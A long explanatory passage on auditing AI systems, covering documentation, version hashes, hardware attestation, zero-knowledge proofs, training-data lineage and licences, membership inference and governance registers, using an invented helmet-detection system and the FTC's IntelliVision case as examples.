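Galdon Clavell (2023), in *Checklist for AI Auditing*, written for the European Data Protection Board, starts with the model card and uses it to draw a system map. The auditor can draft the map, which the developers then complete and correct. It distinguishes the model, the technical system around it, and the whole process, which runs until someone acts on the result. Drawing the map is also a good test of the documents. If an auditor cannot tell from them where a resized image goes, for example, the auditor can ask about it in the walkthrough.

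Following the checklist, the auditor also looks for a digital signature over the code and its accompanying files, a version history with the training parameters for each version, and defined thresholds for using the results. The auditor should also look for a statement of when or where the system is unsuitable, which for the helmet detector might be night work or sites where workers wear hoods.

Reading these materials takes some technical skill. An auditor who can't read the code has to rely on the engineer's account of it, which is the weakest kind of evidence. The UK's National Audit Office expects auditors to understand common coding languages and the basics of cloud services. It worked with the public audit bodies of Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Germany on a catalogue of audit questions for machine learning.

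### The documentation that Annex IV requires

For high-risk systems in the European Union, the law sets a minimum for what the auditor should find. European Commission's *Article 11*, the Commission's online text of that article of the AI Act, obliges the provider to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. The contents appear in European Commission's *Annex IV*. The items that concern design are:

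- the system's intended purpose, its version and how this relates to earlier versions
- the hardware it runs on, the other systems it interacts with, and the versions of relevant software and firmware
- the steps of its development, including any pretrained system or outside tool and how the provider used or modified it
- its general logic, what it optimises for, and the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
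- its architecture, explaining how the software components feed into one another, and the computing resources used to develop, train and test it
- the measures for human oversight and cybersecurity
- any changes planned in advance, and the relevant changes made during the system's life
- the testing procedures, with logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

The rest of the annex covers the training data, performance measures, risk management, the standards applied and monitoring after sale.

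The requirement to give reasons is probably the most useful to an auditor, because a developer can reconstruct most of the other items from the code but not, for example, the reason for setting a threshold at 0.6. The list also requires the provider to state the version, but not to have a technical means of proving that a particular device runs it. A provider could therefore have a complete and accurate file on version 3 while half its customers still use version 2.

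Small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", can supply the same elements on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. This spares a small helmet company much paperwork, but its auditor may have to get more detail from the walkthrough.

### What the architecture reveals

An auditor who knows the architecture can predict some failures before running a test. The invented camera has a 90-degree lens, so at a distance of *d* metres it captures a strip 2*d* metres wide. After resizing, that strip is 640 pixels across. A head 0.25 metres wide occupies 640 × 0.25 ÷ (2*d*), or 80/*d*, pixels, which is 8 pixels at 10 metres, 4 at 20 metres and 2 at 40 metres. Two pixels are very unlikely to show whether someone is wearing a helmet, so if the brochure gives a range of 40 metres, the auditor knows to test at that distance first.

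Other weak points come from how the parts fit together. Many detectors discard boxes that overlap heavily to avoid reporting one head twice, so they may count two workers standing close together as one. A detector that processes each frame separately keeps no record of a worker who has just stepped behind a pillar. The dependency list shows what the system inherited. The 640-pixel limit may come from the public pretrained model, whose general training images may have included few people seen from above.

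An auditor can't tell from any of this what the detector has learned. Its behaviour depends on the weights, and two detectors with the same architecture can behave differently after different training. One might respond to the shape of a helmet and the other to the colour of a safety vest, even though their diagrams are identical. The National Audit Office contrasts machine learning with traditional algorithms, such as the model that determined A-level exam results in 2020, whose rules auditors can usually read. With machine learning, it isn't always certain from outside what rules the system will produce. An auditor can use the architecture to choose tests, but has to run them to find out how the system behaves.

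### Checking that it is the same system

Auditors compare three versions of a system: the one described in the documents, the one that produced the test results and the one in use. Their main tool is a cryptographic hash, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The string stays the same unless the file changes, and changing even a single weight produces a very different string. Nobody knows a practical way to build a different file that gives the same string.

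The auditor of the helmet system would calculate the hash of the weights file in the model registry and compare it with the hash in the test report, then do the same with the file on a camera at site 7. Matching hashes mean the weights are identical, but the threshold or the resizing code could still differ, so the auditor also has to hash the configuration and the program, ideally as one package.

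Auditors also need to connect the source code to the program built from it that runs on the cameras. Most developers keep code in a system that gives each saved state, called a commit, an identifier calculated from its contents and history. The build log should record the commit, the versions of outside software and the hash of the finished program. If the log is complete and correct, the auditor can trace the program on a camera back to its source code. A stronger check is to rebuild the program from the same commit and see whether the hash matches, but this works only if the developer has removed things that vary between builds, such as timestamps.

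Sometimes the hashes differ for a good reason. Developers often compress a model to fit on a small device by storing each weight with fewer digits. The compressed file is a different model and needs its own tests. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of the language model Llama 3.1 that answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly in a standard knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version. They attribute the gap to compression and to a difference in how much text the two versions could take in.

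Rerunning a reported result checks all the parts of the system together. Suppose the helmet developer reports detecting 188 of 200 bare heads, but the auditor runs the same 200 images through the supposedly identical system and gets 171. Hardware can cause tiny differences, but a gap of 17 heads needs an explanation. Perhaps the laboratory brightened the images before testing and nobody recorded it, which checking the hash of the weights would not reveal.

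All these checks show the system at only one moment. Brundage and colleagues propose continuous automated monitoring for things that change fast, including drift in a system's configuration. In the helmet system, each camera could send its package's hash every night to a log the auditor can read.

### Hardware attestation

A camera that reports its own hash could be running altered software that always reports the expected one. Hardware attestation instead relies on a chip that the auditee cannot easily alter to report what software is running. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator cannot normally read or change what runs there. The chip signs a statement of what software it loaded, using a key that nobody can extract.

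Schnabl and colleagues built an audit procedure on this, which works as follows:

1. The TEE starts from a published software image. The chip hashes what it has loaded and signs the hash together with a new encryption key.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the hash with that of the published image. The developer then uploads the model and the auditor uploads the tests, both encrypted so that only the TEE can open them. Neither side sees the other's material.
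3. The TEE hashes the model and the tests, runs the tests and signs a statement that ties both hashes to the result. The statement goes into a public log.
4. When a customer later uses the service, a TEE loads the model, compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model.

This would resolve a common dispute, since the helmet developer could keep its weights secret and the auditor could do the same with the test images. It would also catch honest mistakes, such as installing the wrong version.

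Cost used to be a serious objection. The prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of words). That is about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an unprotected graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large models. Most of the difference came from not using a graphics processor, and the protection itself only roughly doubled the cost.

Newer graphics processors have the protection built in. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with and without it on one machine with up to eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. With the protection on, a language model ran about 1 to 3 per cent slower and training was 10 to 13 per cent slower. Badly configured software ran 30 to 40 per cent slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. They measured only speed, not whether the protection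 holds against an attacker, and they left out the time that attestation takes.

Few customers can use any of this yet. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the services through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to models and found none that ran them in a TEE customers could check. Ansari thinks this is because the vendors haven't decided to offer it, and estimates the work would take two to three years. A signed certificate for every answer, as in step 4, is perhaps five to ten years away. Three of the four vendors have offered tools that produce evaluation reports, but none signs the results cryptographically.

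The security problem is harder to solve than the cost. In October 2025, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* confirmed that researchers had read encrypted data by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. AMD plans no fix because it never meant the product to resist physical attacks. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* describes similar weaknesses in a technology that Nvidia and Intel also sell. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that makers gave up resistance to physical attacks to keep overhead very low.

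This matters in an audit because the organisation under examination often owns the machine. If the helmet detector runs on a computer in the developer's office, the people being audited could tamper with the chip. Attestation is more convincing when the computer belongs to a cloud company with no stake in the result, although the auditor must then trust that company as well as the chipmaker. Even perfect attestation covers only what happens inside the TEE, so it cannot show that the camera was pointing at the building site.

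### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer convince the auditor that a particular model produced a particular output, without revealing the weights. It relies on mathematics alone and needs no special chip. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *zkComposer*. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without disclosing them. Both sides write the model's calculations as a long set of equations, which requires the architecture to be public. The developer runs the model on the input and commits to the intermediate numbers as well. The auditor then sends random challenges. If any equation does not hold, the developer is extremely unlikely to answer them correctly.

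A small example shows why random challenges work. Take the formula *h*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*xy*, and suppose the developer has to prove the sum of *h* over the four combinations in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the sum is 4. The developer adds up the two cases of *y* while leaving *x* as a variable, which gives 4*x*, and sends this to the auditor. The auditor checks that the values of 4*x* at 0 and 1 add up to 4, then picks a random number for *x*, say 7. The developer now has to show that the two cases of *y* really add up to 28 when *x* is 7. They repeat the procedure for *y*, after which the auditor needs to check *h* at only one random point.

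A dishonest developer who claims that the sum is 5 has to send a different expression, such as 5*x*. This passes the first check, but at 7 it gives 35, while the correct value is 28. The two expressions agree only at 0, and real systems draw the random number from a range so large that picking a point where they agree is practically impossible. The developer must then defend another false number in the next round. The auditor repeats this process layer by layer, working back from the model's output to the input and the committed weights.

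Such a proof takes much longer to produce than to check. Sanjaya and colleagues measured 147.7 seconds to prove one run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, though the run itself took under a tenth of a second. They cut this to 30.6 seconds by dividing the proof into parts that 192 processor cores work on at once. For VGG16, an older image-recognition model, they reduced the time from 67 seconds to 20.6, and checking took less than 3 milliseconds.

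Figures for other systems differ, as does the equipment used. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a system that needs 2.2 seconds per image for VGG16 and 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B, a small language model by current standards. *ZKTorch* (2025) includes proofs made on a server with 4 terabytes of memory for an object detector, the same kind of model as the invented helmet system.

At 20.6 seconds per frame, proving a day's output from one camera that takes a frame every second would occupy the 192-core machine for nearly three weeks. If the developer has committed to the weights and can no longer alter the logged scores, the auditor could instead pick 500 frames at random and receive the proofs in about three hours. These times are for VGG16, which only classifies whole images, so a detector might take longer. The developer needs to compute the commitment to the released weights only once,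 and later audits can reuse it, as *zkLLMPoT* (2026) notes of its own method for proving how a model was trained.

Lighter methods check less of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof for Llama 2 7B, which took 388 seconds, with a scheme that commits to all the intermediate numbers in about 6 milliseconds and reveals only those along one path through the network. The lighter scheme's proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes against 183 kilobytes. A single check could miss a dishonest change elsewhere in the network, so an auditor would want to run many.

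A proof also covers only the calculation encoded in it. *Hermes Seal* (2026) proves in 0.14 seconds whether a vehicle's detections pass a performance test. In its example of five images, the vehicle found four of five safety-critical objects and failed, because the test required all five. The proof takes the list of detections as given, so it confirms that the test was scored correctly but not that the vehicle's model produced those detections.

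Ansari found no vendor that offers zero-knowledge proofs and judges that they need years of research before they suit the largest models. The helmet developer can get most of the benefit much more easily by letting the auditor rerun the sampled frames on a supervised computer. Proofs are worth using mainly where the developer will not give outsiders any access to the weights.

### Where walkthroughs go wrong

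The most common problem is an outdated diagram. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, since they work on several projects at once in a fast-moving industry. If the helmet team added the five-minute rule in a hurry after customers complained, they may never have updated the diagram. An auditor who relied on it would then describe an earlier version of the system. The auditor can avoid this by following the real frame through the system and noting each point where its path differs from the diagram.

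Undocumented preprocessing is hard to spot because it is often in a short script outside the main code. Besides rerunning the tests, the auditor can save the image just before it enters the detector, once in the laboratory and once on site, and compare the two files.

Some suppliers refuse access. The National Audit Office warns that public bodies often lack the skills to build AI systems and depend on commercial suppliers, so they may take on a model without understanding how to maintain it or keep it lawful. A body in this position cannot answer the auditor's questions, and its supplier may have no duty to. The supplier might agree to speak to the auditor alone, under a confidentiality agreement. Otherwise the auditor can only test the component from outside and state in the report what they could not examine. Customers can avoid this by negotiating a right of audit before they sign the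 contract, while the supplier still wants the sale.

Lawyers or managers may also coach engineers to answer only what the auditor asks. An engineer can truthfully say "The threshold is 0.6" if that is the default, even if support staff have raised it to 0.8 at four sites. It is better for the auditor to ask to see something, such as the current threshold at every site, sorted by value. The auditor can also put the same question to a developer and to someone on the support desk, or ask what broke most recently and how staff fixed it, which is difficult to explain without mentioning how the system really works.

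### How an auditee can prepare

Preparation saves both sides time. In *Why Walkthroughs Break Down*, Englehaupt complains that walkthroughs in financial audits run late and produce incomplete evidence, leaving teams to chase answers for months, and blames auditors who treat them as a series of meetings instead of a defined process. The auditee can help by naming one person who can answer for each step, including steps handled by suppliers, and by setting up the auditor's user accounts before the visit.

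The most useful preparation is for the auditee to trace one of its own cases through the system a few weeks before the audit. The helmet team would probably discover the five-minute rule and the site-by-site thresholds this way. It should then correct the diagram, date the correction and keep the old version, because an auditor who finds only flawless documents created last week will wonder what they replaced. The team can also list the hashes of every released package and any known gaps. If it has to update the system during the audit, it should tell the auditor which tests were run before the change.

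Rehearsing answers does more harm than good. Engineers should know what the audit covers and which secrets need special handling. Beyond that, they should feel free to say "I don't know" or "that isn't how it works any more".

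## Tracing where the data came from

Matching hashes can show that the cameras run the weights the developer tested, but they don't provide any information about the images used to train those weights. To trace the images, the auditor needs the data lineage, which is the recorded path of each image from its source, through every change, to its use in a model.

Data lineage has limits as evidence. *Auditing AI*, an online essay by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues (not the book of that name), points out that nobody can tell from training data alone whether a hiring system discriminates, because the same data can produce a fair or an unfair model. The auditor can still learn how much care the developer took. Cen and colleagues suggest requiring developers to disclose and justify how they acquired and cleaned their data, including how they obtained each sample.

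*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a minimum record for each part of a training collection: its source, collection method, licence and restrictions, the rules for filtering and removing duplicates, and the dataset versions used in training. The record should also include approvals and any exceptions made for particular sources. Auditors may want to read the exceptions first, because each one marks a source that someone had doubts about but used anyway. A set of labelled photographs also needs a record of who labelled each image and whether the image was used for training or testing.

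For one image in the invented helmet dataset, the record might look like this.

| Field | Entry | What the auditor compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Site 4, camera 2 | The installer's notes and other frames from that camera |
| Collection date | 14 March 2025 | The time stored in the original video file |
| Licence or consent | Agreement with the building firm, 2 April 2025 | The signed agreement and the notice to workers |
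| Filtering | Passed the blur filter, kept from a burst of five frames | The filter's code and its log of rejected frames |
| Labelling | One bare head, marked by labeller 6 | The instructions in force that day and any second label |
| Split | Training | The list of files the training program read |
| Version | Dataset 3 | The hash of the dataset's file list |

### One image backwards, one site forwards

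The auditor draws this image at random from the list of files the training program read, then works upward through the table. The image is in dataset 3, and its hash matches. The labelling contractor's file records one bare head, but the picture also shows a second worker in a hood, a case the labelling instructions don't cover. The filter's log includes the other four frames of the burst. The auditor confirms the camera and the date from the original video.

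The building firm signed its agreement on 2 April, 19 days after the camera recorded the frame. The agreement may cover earlier footage, or the developer may have had no permission at the time. The auditor now has the same question about everything else the developer collected at site 4 before 2 April.

The firm's signature covers only the firm's rights, and the workers in the picture may also have rights under data-protection law. Under Galdon Clavell's checklist, the auditor looks for permissions to reuse data and data-sharing agreements, and asks whether the developer can trace intermediate data as well as inputs. For the helmet system, intermediate data would include the cropped and resized copies.

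Auditors can also trace forwards from a data source to the datasets and models that used it. Suppose the owner of site 4 withdraws permission, and the auditor asks what used that site's images. The developer names datasets 2 and 3 and the two detectors trained on them. A search of the training logs also finds a compressed copy for older cameras and an abandoned experiment with night footage. The developer also used site 4's images in choosing the threshold of 0.6, so they influenced even a detector that never trained on them, which few developers would think to record.

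### Reconciling the counts

The simplest check is whether the image counts add up. Suppose the helmet developer received 52,000 frames. The blur filter rejected 7,400, a search for duplicates removed 3,900, and the labelling contractor returned 700 as too unclear to label. That leaves the 40,000 labelled images, which the developer divided into 32,000 for training, 4,000 for choosing settings and 4,000 for testing. The developer should have a log of the frames removed at each step.

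If the training log shows 32,600 images, the extra 600 may be test images that someone copied into the wrong folder, or footage from a thirteenth site whose owner never signed an agreement. Totals can also match by coincidence if someone removes 600 images and adds 600 others, so the auditor should compare the lists of file hashes as well.

A developer's file count may include altered copies of the same photograph. Software can turn one photograph into twenty by flipping it, cropping it or changing the brightness. This is a normal and useful training technique, but it adds no new workers or sites. The auditor should therefore ask for the number of original frames, days and sites as well as the number of files.

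### How many records to sample

Nobody will trace 40,000 images by hand. The auditor can reuse the calculation that gave 59 staged trials for the helmet detector, with *p* as the share of untraceable records and *n* as the number of records drawn at random. Setting (1 − *p*) to the power *n* equal to 5 per cent and solving for *n* gives the zero-failure sample size:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

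For *p* = 1 per cent, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, or 298.07, which the auditor rounds up to 299. If all 299 records trace back to a source, the auditor can state with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the records are untraceable. More exactly, if the true rate were 1 per cent or higher, a sample with no untraceable records would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. To claim a rate below 0.1 per cent, the auditor needs 2,995 records. If the auditor plans to tolerate one untraceable record, the 1 per cent claim requires 473 records.

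The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The auditor draws from a complete list, and every record on it has the same chance of selection. Records that the developer left off the list cannot turn up in the sample.
- The auditor decides beforehand what "traceable" means, and doesn't replace an awkward record with an easier one.
- Each check gives the right answer. A forged agreement would count as a success.
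- The list is long compared with the sample, so that each draw barely changes the odds of the next. With 40,000 records the error is tiny and makes the result slightly cautious.

Even a perfect result can miss a serious problem, because just under 1 per cent of 40,000 images is nearly 400. If 300 untraceable images all came from one small site, the auditor would have about a one in ten chance of missing them all. It is sensible to draw a further sample from each site and to trace some records from the original footage to the dataset, since only this reverse tracing will reveal frames that disappeared without a log entry.

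### Labels, leaks and deletions

A traceable image can still have a wrong label. The auditor reads the labelling instructions and looks for cases they omit, such as hoods, caps or a helmet carried in the hand. Then two people label the same images without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they judge 1,000 heads, each marks 100 as bare, and they agree on 940. Two people who each marked a random tenth of the heads would agree 82 per cent of the time, so 94 per cent agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Of the 130 heads that at least one of them called bare, they agreed on only 70. If the developer kept the first label in each dispute without recording the disagreement, the detector learned one person's habits from the other 60.

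The auditor next checks for leakage, meaning test images that the model has in effect already seen in training. An ordinary hash finds only identical files. To find near-duplicates, the auditor can use a perceptual hash, which gives similar pictures similar codes. One common type shrinks each picture to 8 rows of 9 grey squares and records whether each square is brighter than its right-hand neighbour, which yields 64 bits. Unrelated pictures differ in about half the bits, while consecutive frames differ in very few. The auditor compares every test image with every training image and inspects the closest pairs.

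Leakage can make a system look better than it is. Suppose 40 per cent of the test images have a near-duplicate in the training data, and the detector is right on 99 per cent of those but only 85 per cent of the rest. The developer would report 0.4 × 99 + 0.6 × 85, or 90.6 per cent, but a customer with a new site should expect 85 per cent at best. Almost all frames from a fixed camera look alike, so no similarity cut-off works well for removing near-duplicates. It is better to keep whole sites out of training and test on those.

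Deletions are harder to confirm because the auditor has to check that data is absent. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books is a large recent example. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the settlement was for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and received final court approval on 20 July 2026. Anthropic must destroy the pirated datasets and certify that it trained no deployed model on them. The certification requires tracing the books forward to the models, because deleting the datasets doesn't show whether they were used in training.

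In the helmet audit, the auditor would take a sample of deletion requests and search for each requested image in the dataset, the backups, the labelling contractor's files and the folders of cropped copies. Searching by perceptual hash is better than searching by file name, because engineers rename files. Deleting an image doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it, so the model needs retraining if the image's influence must also be removed.

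Good deletion practice can leave the auditor with little to examine. Galdon Clavell's checklist therefore covers both whether the organisation has time limits for erasing personal data and whether it has a policy for keeping a sample of training data for audits, at acceptable risk to the people concerned. A list of hashes can help, because the auditor can use it to recognise a deleted image that turns up again, even if no one kept a copy.

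### Where the trail breaks

The helmet developer can produce records for its own 40,000 images, but not for the images used to train the pretrained model it started from. Its records for that model normally begin with the download. A bought dataset leaves the same gap in the records unless the seller provides its source records with the files.

Public documentation rarely shows where a model's data came from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Only 7.1 per cent of the descriptions listed the model's training datasets, and 29.6 per cent named the earlier model it was built from. In a set of 3,338 datasets, 96.5 per cent had no licence file.

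ImageNet-1K, a standard training set in computer vision, declares no licence, which by default leaves all rights with the owners. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the model ConvNeXt was trained on it but carried the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so a developer who read only ConvNeXt's label would have no reason to suspect a problem. The researchers traced ImageNet-1K forwards to 243 models, 208 of them with a declared licence, and 1,709 applications.

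When the auditor reaches such a break, they can ask the supplier for records or look for a published description of the original collection. If neither exists, the auditor should report that the lineage is complete from the download onwards and unknown before it. The 299-record sample applies only to the lineage after the download.

### What audits of dataset licences have found

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning experts, has traced many public datasets further back than most users do. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covered 44 popular collections for fine-tuning language models, containing 1,858 datasets. The auditors gathered every licence reported by hosting sites and papers, then searched for one that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself and not just to the accompanying code. They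 sorted the results by whether the licence allowed commercial use, required credit or required derivatives to carry the same terms. Where a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.

The licence was missing for 72 per cent of the datasets on the code-hosting site GitHub, 69 per cent on Hugging Face and 70 per cent on Papers with Code. The annotators cut the missing share to about 30 per cent by going back to the sources. They also judged the sites' labels too permissive in 29 per cent of cases on GitHub, 27 per cent on Hugging Face and 16 per cent on Papers with Code.

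Those last figures include restricted datasets for which the site showed no licence. Datasets with labels that were too permissive are more worrying for a buyer. Of the 432 datasets that the annotators found to be restricted to non-commercial or academic use, 122 (28 per cent) had a label on Hugging Face that allowed commercial use. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook the licence on the code for a licence on the data.

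The second audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covered 3,916 datasets published between 1990 and 2024. Annotators traced each one to its original sources, sometimes through a chain of repositories, websites and papers, and read the sources' terms too. Only 25 per cent of the text datasets, 33 per cent of the speech datasets and 32 per cent of the video datasets had non-commercial licences. But when Longpre and colleagues counted the sources' terms, non-commercial restrictions applied to 99.8 per cent of the text, 78 per cent of the hours of speech and 99 per cent of the hours of video.

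Much of the text came from AI models whose owners forbid using the output to build competitors, and much of the speech and video came from sites such as YouTube. Whether the sources' terms bind someone who obtained the data from a third party is disputed, so the gap doesn't mean that nearly all this data is unlawful to use. An auditor should still read the source's terms as well as the dataset's licence.

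Jewitt and colleagues extended the tracing to finished products. They followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and 62.3 per cent included at least one item with no declared licence. They also checked how often the application still had the dataset's type of licence. Permissive licences were kept in 95.1 per cent of cases, but every type that imposes real obligations was kept in less than 7 per cent.

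Jewitt and colleagues compare licence labels, and a changed label isn't always a breach. Popular datasets appear in thousands of chains, so they weigh heavily in the totals. The sample includes only models that declare their training data. Most models don't, and the study can't show whether those do better or worse. The top tenth of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5 per cent of the cases in which a model gained a licence that its dataset lacked, so an auditor could catch most of these cases by checking a short list of well-known datasets.

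### Looking for the data in the model

All the checks so far depend on records that the auditee or its suppliers kept. Membership inference tries to work without those records by testing whether a model behaves as if it had been trained on a particular item. A language model usually gives a slightly higher probability to a text it was trained on. The tester measures that probability and, ideally, compares it with the one from a similar model that wasn't trained on the text, since some texts are easy to predict anyway.

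Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran an unusually well-controlled test. They repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, but added one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs to the data, choosing by coin flip. They compared the result with the developer's released model, which was trained on the same data in the same order but without the added documents.

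With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unused documents, the basic method caught 3.8 per cent of the new documents that the model had seen once. A refined score raised this to 8.8 per cent, and setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised it to 31.4 per cent. If a developer had used 100 of 1,000 suspect documents, an auditor using the basic method would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag nine. A real auditor would not have such a perfect comparison model, and without any comparison model, the methods did little better than guessing.

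Whole collections are much easier to detect because small signals add up. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. They needed 87 pairs when they used a published earlier version of the model for comparison. The unused documents must be of the same kind as the suspect ones. When they compared 13 scientific papers that the model had never seen with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Repetition also makes detection easier, and the method caught most papers that the model had seen between four and eight times.

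Other recent tests on documents from general training also gave weak results. They measure AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random training document above a random unused one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reached 0.68. In *CheckMIABench* (2026), no method did significantly better than 0.5 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

Training data is easier to identify in fine-tuned models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) identified 66.3 per cent of the passages used to fine-tune GPT-2, again at 1 per cent false positives, compared with 17.5 per cent for the previous best method. The helmet detector is also an adapted model, but its training data may not be as easy to identify. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) re-tested a leading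 method and found that its advantage largely disappears when developers guard against overfitting or adapt a pretrained model. It recommends the method more for ranking items by risk than for deciding whether a particular item was in the training data.

Building-site video is full of near-duplicates, which also make it harder to test whether a particular record was in the training data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, trained language models on near-copies of news articles but not on the articles themselves. A test calibrated to a 1 per cent false-positive rate wrongly identified 99.7 per cent of the absent articles as training data. Removing close duplicates and retraining did not fix this, because looser copies remained. In image classification, near-copies almost completely hid the effect of training on the exact picture.

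In the helmet audit, a positive result for one frame might occur because the model was trained on the frame recorded a second later. The auditor could report that the developer probably used footage of that scene, but not that specific file. If the owner of the site had refused all permission, this could be enough. A negative result would prove very little, so membership inference is a poor way to confirm that data was deleted.

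### Proving what went into training

A developer can collect proof during training to convince outsiders that its lineage records are accurate. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a checker which data produced a given set of weights. In their method, the developer commits in advance to the random numbers that determine the order of the data. The checker then looks for the brief overfitting that occurs just after a model trains on an example. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that this fails when the developer doesn't know all the data before training. It also lists as unsolved the problem of proving that a developer did not use certain data.

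*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses both whether data was included in training and whether it was excluded. At each update of the weights, the software records a fingerprint of the weights before and after, and a hash of the data in that batch. It links the records in a chain, so nobody can alter one later without breaking the rest. It also replays a random 1 per cent of the updates to see whether the stated data produces the stated change.

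The calculation for the 299 records also applies here. If the replays are independent and always expose a false update, a developer has a 99 per cent chance of getting away with one fake update, but less than a 5 per cent chance with 299. In tests, the system was nearly certain to detect tampering at the levels other researchers have found harmful. On a model with 2 billion weights, it made training at most 19 per cent slower and used at most 11 per cent more memory. Liu and Sharma describe it as the first such system to work on language models of this size with practical overhead, although the largest commercial models are far bigger.

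The fast version is open to tampering, like attestation on a machine that the auditee owns, because it relies on a disguised program on the developer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or modify this program. The chain also has to start when training does, so it can't be used for the many models already in use. A hash can show that a certain file went into training, but not who took the photograph or whether the workers in it had agreed, so the auditor still needs the agreement with site 4.

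### IntelliVision's "millions of faces"

In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a case that involved counting the people in a training set. IntelliVision Technologies, a Californian company, sold face-recognition software used in home security systems and smart-home panels. The FTC's *Complaint* quotes claims from the company's website between late 2018 and early 2024, including "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces".

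According to the complaint, IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 different people, then created variants of the same images and faces. The FTC challenged the claim about faces, but the website also advertised training on "millions of images". That wording might have been literally true, since ten variants of each person would be enough to reach a million images.

It also alleged that the company had no testing to support its claim of zero bias. IntelliVision had submitted its software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that tests face recognition, in 2019, 2022 and 2023. In the published results, error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023, the software was not among the 100 best at recognising two pictures of the same person, although the company had told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest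 on the market. A third group of allegations concerned the company's claim that no photo or video could fool the system.

IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order*. The company may not make claims about accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing. It must document the source and number of the test images, the number of different people in them and any techniques used to modify the images. The FTC approved the final order 5–0. When it announced the settlement, the FTC said each violation of a final order could cost up to $51,744.

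The documentation rule would let an auditor see that a million altered pictures show only 100,000 people, but it applies to test images, not training images. The order prohibits misrepresentations about accuracy, performance across groups and spoofing, but its list doesn't mention the size of the training set. To check a new claim about "millions of faces", an auditor would have to get the company's training records and count the people in them.

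## Testing the registers of risks, decisions and incidents

An auditor can learn from data lineage what went into a model, but not who decided to release it, which risks they accepted or what has gone wrong since. The auditor looks for this in the governance registers, which are the organisation's records of its AI systems, risks, approvals, changes, incidents and suppliers. A register can be a specialised database or a shared spreadsheet, and its format matters much less than whether people record things as they happen.

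| Register | What an entry should contain | Where the auditor looks for the same fact |
|---|---|---|
| System inventory | Name, purpose, owner, version, where the system runs | Invoices, cloud accounts, network traffic |
| Risk register | The harm and its cause, the owner, the controls, the remaining risk and who accepted it | Site visits, test results, complaints |
| Approval log | The decision, who took it and when, the evidence they saw, any conditions | Emails, minutes, release dates |
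| Change log | What changed and why, who changed it, the tests beforehand | Code history, settings files, hashes |
| Incident log | What happened and when, whom it affected, the cause, the repair | Support tickets, accident books, outage notices |
| Supplier list | What each supplier provides, the contract, any right of audit | Payments, the dependency list |

Entries in different registers should refer to one another. If the hypothetical helmet system misses a worker in a hood, the developer should log the incident, revise the matching risk, approve a fix and record the new version. The auditor can pick one incident and follow it through the other registers, as they followed one camera frame through the system.

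### One risk entry for the helmet system

An entry in the invented developer's risk register might read as follows:

- Risk 7: the detector misses bare heads far from the camera, so nobody warns a worker standing under a moving load
- Cause: software shrinks each frame to 640 pixels wide, which leaves too little detail beyond about 20 metres
- Owner: head of site operations
- Rating before controls: likelihood 4 out of 5, severity 5 out of 5, total 20
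- Controls: installers place a camera within 20 metres of every lifting zone. Each month, with the crane switched off, support staff walk through the zone bare-headed ten times, and they move the camera if the system catches fewer than nine walks
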